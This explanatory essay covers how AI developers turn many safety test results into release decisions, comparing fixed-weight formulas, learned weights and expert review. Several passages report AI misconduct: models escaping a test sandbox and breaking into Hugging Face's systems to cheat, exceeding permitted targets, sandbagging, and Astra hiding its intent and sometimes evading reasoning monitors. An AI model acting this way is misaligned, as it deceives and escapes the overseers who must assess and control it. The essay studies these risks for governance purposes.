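# Combining many safety evaluations into an AI release decision: fixed weights, learned weights and expert judgment

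## From many test scores to one release decision

Before a company releases a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current ability), its staff and outside testers run many safety evaluations. Some are exams with an answer key. In others, experts plan a simulated attack with the model's help and grade the result, or testers give the model a task and record what it does. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual sequence as a variety of tests followed by analysis of the results. That analysis has to end in one release decision. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several results into one finding or decision.

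A developer can combine evaluation results in three main ways. It can add them up with fixed weights, usually equal ones, estimate the weights from data, or use holistic expert review, in which people weigh all the evidence together and reach a finding without a set formula. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s, mostly on questions whose answers eventually became known. Severe harm from an AI model is a harder case because there are so few past outcomes to check a rule against.

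### Capabilities, propensities and thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221.

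That result is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that the open model gpt-oss-120b also beats the experts, by 40.7% to 22%. An exam doesn't test access to materials and equipment or practical laboratory skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. All these tests concern biology, but their results point in different directions, so a release decision requires some rule for combining them.

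A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. For its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI built the test after an incident it disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would help them cheat.

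*PropensityBench* (2025), a test suite that gives models simulated dangerous tools, distinguishes what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it would do (its propensities). Knowing one is not enough to determine the other. As CSIS points out, an obedient model may help a malicious user do great damage, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do any. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), capabilities show which harms are possible, but estimating how likely they are also requires information about propensities.

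A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity can discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, given suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human direction. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra met this threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. A model at CB-2 can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

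None of these descriptions includes a test score. To connect scores to the descriptions, a developer may set an indicative threshold, which is a score on one test, chosen in advance, that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. Anthropic uses the experts' score of 0.221 on the virology exam as an indicative threshold.

### Three levels of combination

Combination happens at three levels, and an argument about one of them need not carry over to the others.

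**Items into a score.** A percentage of correct answers is already a sum with equal weights, and hardly anyone objects to it. Other methods involve more choices. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the AI security company Irregular groups tasks by difficulty, runs each task several times and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls below a preset rate, such as 10%. With a preset rate of 50%, the same model would get a lower level. Irregular accepts that one number loses detail but argues that decision-makers need one.

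Test conditions matter too. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case even with such precautions.

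Anthropic's September card gave mixed evidence on whether the model crosses CB-1. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just over an indicative threshold of 0.80. It cleared the exam threshold easily. On a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" mark required meeting them for all ten. Biology experts rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and one chemist rated it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and treated it as though it had. It found that the model does not cross CB-2.

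OpenAI rates each kind of harm separately and does not average the ratings. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts capability tests into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the model's ratings as High, Critical and High, respectively.

After weighing test findings and safeguards, a developer may release a model as it stands, release it with safeguards, restrict it to some users, or hold it back. It can also combine these options, so the decision is seldom a plain yes or no. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic did not at first release an earlier model, Claude Mythos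 Preview, to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, could name only one precedent for this, OpenAI's GPT-2.

A bad result can also lead the developer to fix the model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading DNA screening. The testers told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The public release followed on November 17.

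### The weighted sum

Most of the dispute over formulas concerns the middle level, scores into a finding. The general form is

S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

where k is the number of tests, each z is a result on a common scale and each w is the weight of that test. If S exceeds a cut-off c, the rule raises the alarm.

A common scale is necessary because raw results come in different units. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a statistical ability scale for a model's hazardous knowledge, a graded rubric for its resistance to manipulation, and a proportion for its refusals. They write that adding these up would be meaningless, so they report a profile of separate entries. The usual remedy is to standardise the results by subtracting a reference group's average from each raw score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores spread.

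z = (x − average) / standard deviation

A z of 1 means one standard deviation above the group's average. If a high raw score is good, as with a refusal rate, its z has to change sign so that a higher z always means a more worrying result.

In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, three open models scored 25.7, 27.3 and 40.7 on a virology test. If these models are the reference group, the mean is 31.2 and the standard deviation is 8.2, so the top model, gpt-oss-120b, has a z of about 1.15. Its z on a companion test about human pathogens is 1.05, which gives it an S of 2.2 with equal weights. Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 27.3 on the virology test, has an S of about −0.6, yet it also beat the human experts on both tests. A standardised score only shows how a model compares with its peers, so the cut-off c has to account for whether those peers are safe.

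Standardising therefore resolves only the arithmetical part of Jin and colleagues' complaint, because one standard deviation of extra knowledge may not be as dangerous as one standard deviation of extra compliance. Any judgement about how dangerous each is relative to the other goes into the weights, and the three approaches differ in who or what sets them.

A person chooses fixed weights before the results come in. The most common choice is equal (unit) weights, where every standardised result counts the same. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called any weighted sum an "improper linear model" if its weights were not chosen to best fit outcome data. Learned weights are estimated from past cases, using regression or a related method. This requires a criterion, which is the outcome the combined score is meant to predict. Here the criterion is severe harm or a proxy for it.

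In holistic expert review, the experts don't write down weights, and they may give the same result more weight for one model than for the next. They may set out their reasoning in a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) or leave much of it unstated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe", and asks what higher number would have triggered the next biology threshold. He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

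The form of the rule matters as well as its weights. A compensatory rule lets a reassuring result on one test offset a worrying result on another. A weighted sum is compensatory whatever its weights. An any-trigger rule calls for stopping or escalating if any result exceeds its limit. Irregular mixes the two ideas when it moves from capabilities to risks. A model must meet every requirement on at least one path to harm.

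### Two errors and a break-even probability

Every rule will sometimes be wrong, either releasing a dangerous model or withholding a safe one. Withholding a safe model can also harm safety, because defenders can use AI to respond to attacks. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July break-in within hours instead of days. Safeguards can cause a milder version of this loss. Those described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announcement sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

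Let H be the cost of wrongly releasing, D the cost of wrongly withholding, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is dangerous. A correct decision costs nothing. Releasing then has an expected cost of pH, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Withholding is the cheaper choice when

pH > (1 − p)D

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(D + H) > D, and so

p > D / (D + H)

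This is the break-even probability, and it depends only on the ratio of H to D. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should withhold the model when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a wrong release is ten times worse, the break-even probability falls to about 9%. If H is a thousand times D, it falls to 1/1001, or about 0.1%, so reviewers who are 99.8% sure that a model is safe should still withhold it, because the remaining 0.2% chance of danger is above the break-even probability.

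The same calculation explains why so many decisions fall between unrestricted release and withholding the model. If safeguards remove nine tenths of H and leave D unchanged, the ratio of H to D drops from 1,000 to 100 and the break-even probability rises to about 1%. At the same 99.8% confidence, the reviewers can now release the model with safeguards, though they had to withhold it without them.

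For a weighted sum S, the cut-off c should be the score at which p equals D/(D + H). S is not a probability, so converting it to p requires either outcome data or somebody's judgment. The ratio of H to D can't come from any evaluation, because it depends on how much people value the things at stake.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A break-even probability is a simple kind of risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk thresholds as limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, unlike capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. Other industries use numerical risk thresholds. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable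 above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits on acceptable risk from another industry or country, and that few weighed costs against benefits as in the break-even formula. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. Maritime regulators tried to weigh costs against benefits, measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, especially scientific advances.

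Risk thresholds address what society cares about, and one scale can cover both cyberattacks and pathogens. But the risk is hard to estimate, because there are few past AI incidents to learn from and much of the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions. Setting a risk limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that the risk it has found is acceptable, though it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

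## Expert judgment: how developers decide now, and why

Even if developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, someone has to decide when a model has reached one. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a few senior people decide. Both companies run many tests, but neither company's framework contains a formula for turning the results into a decision. The frameworks instead specify which reports those people read, what the reports must cover and who signs.

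### OpenAI: automated tests, then a committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI exercises judgment before any test is run, when it chooses which capabilities to track. A capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and moved it out of the framework, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero in a weighted sum.

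Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, for instance by giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. Models at High need adequate safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development.

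The tests come in two forms. Scalable evaluations are automated and have indicative thresholds. Deep dives are slower checks on what the automated tests found, such as laboratory studies, outside assessments, or sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Testers use a version of the model that seldom refuses, at its most powerful settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting methods may later draw out more.

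OpenAI staff put the automated results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different functions. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or recommend a deep dive. OpenAI writes that the scores inform this finding, which "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", for example how methodologically robust the tests are. A high score on a test whose answers had leaked online could therefore count for less than a middling score on one whose answers had not.

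The indicative thresholds mainly affect how much scrutiny a model gets. If the automated test scores stay below them, the group may clear the model without further work. A score above a threshold is a reason to examine the model more closely, but the group still uses judgment to reach its finding. This is close to an any-trigger rule for deciding which models need more scrutiny.

If the group finds that a model is High or Critical, it makes a second judgment, about safeguards. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI considers two sources of harm: a malicious user, and a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. For malicious users, three kinds of claim can close off a route to harm:

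- the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to trick it;
- monitoring catches misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale;
- only trustworthy people have access.

Every plausible known route needs at least one such claim that holds up. One safeguard may stand in for another on the same route, but excellent monitoring on one route can't make up for no protection on another. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if relaxing them does not meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it stays more protective than the competitor.

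The group has the relevant expertise, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The executive making that decision also has a business to run. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision.

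OpenAI is now changing the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework, citing the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite, while OpenAI's own word is "evolve". The announced change mostly concerns the framework's scope. Version 2 attaches most of its checks to deployment, but the break-in happened during internal testing. By November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

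### Anthropic: a strong argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, centres the decision on a written argument. It has four capability thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological capabilities. The third applies once AI systems have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates research, especially research on AI itself.

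At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" about a particular danger. For CB-1, the developer has to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the model or by stealing it. Anthropic sets no scores, but it lists the kinds of evidence this will probably require, such as a strong case that users can't reliably get round the safeguards.

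The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it in all circumstances. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard for CB-1 and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. It promises to delay development or release for lack of a strong argument only if it is clearly ahead in building AI that can automate research. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match those measures and to delay until it does.

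Anthropic sets out its own argument in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. A new public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors also gets a separate risk analysis at release. For each threat in the Risk Report, Anthropic presents the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, describes the safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. It then assesses overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

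Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards. Both must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on low marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models.

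Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic commits to a full external review when a report covers AI that can automate research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They comment on the report's reasoning and conclusions but have no veto. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

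### Early warnings, numerical limits and European rules

Other developers base more of the decision on numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies share several features, including conditions for halting development and a commitment to test for a model's full abilities, though each takes its own approach.

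Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning evaluations. The company sets each evaluation's alert threshold below the dangerous level of capability, to allow for progress between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the threshold, the score again prompts further assessment, and people decide whether the model has reached the dangerous level.

xAI went further in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which made two test results conditions for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the results can check whether a model complies, and the limits don't move when a launch date approaches.

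How strict such a limit is, however, depends on how hard the test is. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5%, more than one in 20, but it might well have passed on a set of plain requests. A reader can't tell from the failure rate alone whether 8.5% is alarming. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, which shows only that Astra is better.

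European rules require developers to set criteria in advance but don't specify how to combine the evidence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on capabilities, and decide with a safety margin whether a model's risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, signatories must reduce them before going ahead. A company could meet these requirements with a points system or a panel of experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's safety practices to the EU and California laws. On publishing that document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

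### The case for judgment

Under the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic specified evaluations in advance. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced them with an affirmative case, which is an argument that a model is far enough from the capability thresholds. Anthropic said that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

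Anthropic's first policy automatically imposed stricter safeguards if a model showed certain abilities to replicate and adapt on its own. Anthropic had chosen that trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. By 2024 it believed the threshold was too conservative because those abilities did not call for the stricter safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing.

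A test fixed in advance can miss a new risk and lead a developer to release a model it should have withheld, or be too conservative and lead it to withhold a model it should have released. The test's designers may not know which error to expect until they understand the threat better. The affirmative case also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must explain why the model is safe, whatever its scores. With a fixed list of tests, a model that triggers none of them goes ahead even if the list omits something important.

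Anthropic also objected to numbers that were more precise than the science supported. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, a safety margin between the models it had tested and a dangerous level of capability. In 2024 the company wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It also gave up its three-month schedule for comprehensive testing, because the schedule had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

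The threshold for automated research is defined numerically but still leaves much to judgment. A model can cross it if automation doubles the speed of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain.

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. Because the gains multiply, a ninefold yearly gain becomes 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Before a formula could use the speedup, somebody would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and how much of any increase comes from automation rather than from extra staff or chips.

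In July 2026 Anthropic had to revise this threshold to settle a case it had left open. In this case, AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress dry up, so the overall pace stays the same. Progress would be much faster than without AI, but it would not be accelerating. The company decided this does not cross the threshold, which it wants to reserve for the start of runaway self-improvement, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

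Another argument for expert judgment is that the meaning of one test result can depend on other evidence. For example, a model may do badly on a biology test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI tells its testers either to find a method that overcomes sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. In a sum with fixed weights, a low biology score counts equally as evidence of safety whether or not the model was trying. The formula's designers can correct for sandbagging only if they anticipate it, while expert reviewers can correct for it when they first see it.

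The same goes for threats that nobody foresaw, although the Hugging Face break-in is evidence both for and against experts. No formula had a term for a model that escapes from a cybersecurity test to look for the answers, but OpenAI's experts hadn't expected it either. The company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reports from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Experts can respond to the unexpected once they notice it, but in this case they had also chosen what to monitor, and they chose wrongly. Psychologists have studied how often experts make such mistakes, compared with formulas, since the 1950s.

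Anthropic concedes a different weakness, that when developers only have to make a strong argument, people can disagree about what counts as strong, and one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers, so that no company decides alone whether its own case is good enough. Both companies' internal procedures fall well short of that.

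### Safety cases: judgment written down

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, make expert judgment easier to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them back to safety-critical industries, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives aviation and nuclear power as examples. Anthropic took inspiration from safety cases for its 2024 policy.

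A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that criminals cannot use a certain model to cause severe harm through hacking. It divides that claim into smaller ones, each narrow enough to test, and presents the evidence for them. OpenAI's routes to harm and claims about safeguards have much of this structure. Under the claim that the model resists misuse, a reviewer would find Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% and could ask how well it supports that claim.

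On its own it proves little. If a persistent attacker could make ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and getting past one refusal is a long way from a successful attack. But the calculation shows why a developer also needs a claim about monitoring, such as that the company would spot and ban this attacker after the first few tries. A reviewer who sees both claims side by side can ask whether the monitoring really works that fast.

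The structure also shows how doubts build up. If the top claim requires five smaller claims to be true and reviewers are 95% sure of each, their confidence in the top claim is only about 77% if the doubts are independent (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Backup safeguards have the opposite effect. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time if the same trick defeats both. So the experts have to judge whether the safeguards share a weakness, because testing each layer separately would not show this.

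Safety cases for AI are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, called them an "aspirational north star". It argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI doubted that such documents could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The company was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

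### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August and September 2026 shows how the company applies its framework to a hard case. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The announcement included no scores.

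OpenAI acted on the possibility by tightening security around the model, pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and starting to monitor every use in which the model acted as an agent. Anthropic did something similar when it treated its model as though it had crossed CB-1. The break-even formula supports this kind of response because extra monitoring is much less of a burden than shelving a model, so a lower probability of danger is enough to justify it. OpenAI did not say what probability it had in mind.

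OpenAI's framework also had not fully prepared it for a Critical model. Version 2 requires a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it describes safeguards in detail only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but instead it worked out the new requirements while developing Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until August 28. Whether these steps amounted to the required halt depends on when the new safeguards met a Critical standard, which OpenAI also judged.

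On September 1 OpenAI declared Astra Critical and described the evidence. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

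Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

OpenAI published no weights for these results and wrote only that "all together" they led it to its conclusion, but some of its reasoning is visible. The company did not take the perfect score at face value, and it replaced a doubtful test with a fresher one. The expert assessments came closest to the definition of Critical, which concerns unknown flaws. That definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published examples cover only browser software and one operating system, so the company had to infer that a model able to do this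 much could do the same elsewhere. A cut-off score would not have supplied that inference, which went against OpenAI's commercial interest in a quick release.

The decision to release Astra, on September 3, required a different judgment, namely whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's posts on September 1 and its *Safety overview* (2026) contain some evidence that they were and some that they were not.

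| Evidence | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Bearing on release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on cybersecurity jailbreak tests | 91.5% against 59% | Reassuring |
| Attempts to reach off-limits targets in a simulated test | None, against 56% of tests | Reassuring |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About half as many | Reassuring |
| Control over its own written reasoning | Greater | Worrying |
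| Incriminating information in that reasoning | Less likely to appear | Worrying |

The last two rows matter because OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to do badly on evaluations without getting caught, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI said it released the model anyway because these findings came largely from tests in which people had instructed Astra to hide, and because the alignment tests showed that it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

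The reassuring and worrying results are related, though. Half as many flags may mean that Astra misbehaves half as often, or the drop may be partly because it leaves less evidence for a monitor to flag. The test with off-limits targets is more reliable because it counts what the model tried to do. A good reviewer would therefore trust the second row of the table more than the third, whereas a weighted sum with one fixed weight per row would count both in full. Holistic review is attractive because it allows this kind of adjustment, but OpenAI's overview does not say whether its reviewers made it.

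OpenAI attached conditions to its final decision. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and it applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use with tools, and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's standard. Neither post quantifies the remaining risk.

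### A higher rating from the same arguments

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a purer example of judgment. Under its policy, Anthropic assesses misalignment risk in these reports by considering what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how well it monitors them, and then gives an overall level of risk. It expresses that level in words, and in August it raised the rating from "very low" to "low". It gave general uncertainty as the reason, although its arguments still supported "very low".

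This can be perfectly rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they contain a serious mistake. Reviewers who are 99% sure that the arguments are sound should put the risk at

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

If their confidence drops to 90%, the result is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

The risk has almost quadrupled, although no individual argument has changed and no test score has worsened. Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. A weighted sum of test results would not have changed unless its designers had included a term for their confidence in it.

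The adjustment is hard for outsiders to check. If a rating rises because of a test result, they can repeat the test or dispute its relevance. If it rises because of general uncertainty, they would need to know how much confidence the reviewers had lost and how bad they thought a mistake could be, and the labels "very low" and "low" don't show either. Reviewers with the same freedom could also lower a rating because they felt more confident.

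## Fixed equal weights: the argument and its mathematics

A formula with fixed weights removes much of that freedom. Once a developer has chosen the tests and the weights, a model's combined score can change only if a test result does. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that errors in the weights usually matter little. If the measurements are sensible, their sum on a common scale tends to predict an outcome better than an expert who forms an overall impression from the same measurements.

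### Experts measure, the formula adds

Dawes thought experts were still needed because they know which variables to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. For example, they know that good undergraduate grades predict good graduate grades. They can also turn something messy, such as a tissue sample, into useful ratings. In his view, they go wrong when they then merge very different kinds of information into one verdict. He repeated a line from his 1974 paper with Corrigan that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then how to add.

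Einhorn's 1972 study of cancer doctors separates the two skills. The doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated individual features of each sample, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long they had lived. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, and in some cases higher severity ratings went with longer survival. A regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival time. Hogarth (2006), in *On ignoring scientific evidence*, adds that those features could not have been measured any other way, so the formula could not have worked without the doctors. Because Einhorn fitted his weights to data, his result supports Dawes's division of labour but not equal weights in particular.

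AI developers already do the measuring part of this arrangement. When biology experts rated the help they got from Anthropic's model on a scale from 0 to 4, they were coding, which Dawes thought experts did well. His criticism would apply to the next stage, when people combine that rating in their heads with an exam score and the result of a DNA-screening test.

Scores are hard to combine partly because they come in different units. Dawes compares two applicants to graduate school, one with an entrance exam score of 750 and an undergraduate grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers favours the first applicant, because a gap of 0.4 in grades is tiny next to a gap of 70 exam points. Suppose the standard deviations are 75 for the exam and 0.25 for grades (invented figures). The first applicant is then 0.93 standard deviations ahead on the exam and the second is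 1.6 ahead on grades, so the second has the higher total by 0.67. Few people reading the two files would know the standard deviations. Dawes acknowledged that the 1974 paper had not stated the need to standardise, and that equal weights on raw scores would be "nonsensical".

### Five comparisons

Dawes and Corrigan compared several ways of making the same predictions. Each number in this table, from Dawes, is the correlation between a set of predictions and the actual values, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

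| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
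| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none | 0.97 |

For the diagnoses, 29 clinical psychologists worked from 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For the grades, 80 graduate students in Illinois and 41 in Oregon each received ten measures of the same 90 psychology students. The faculty ratings were of graduate students at Oregon, and the judges were the committee that had admitted them. In the ellipse experiment, people estimated values that the experimenters had calculated from each ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness.

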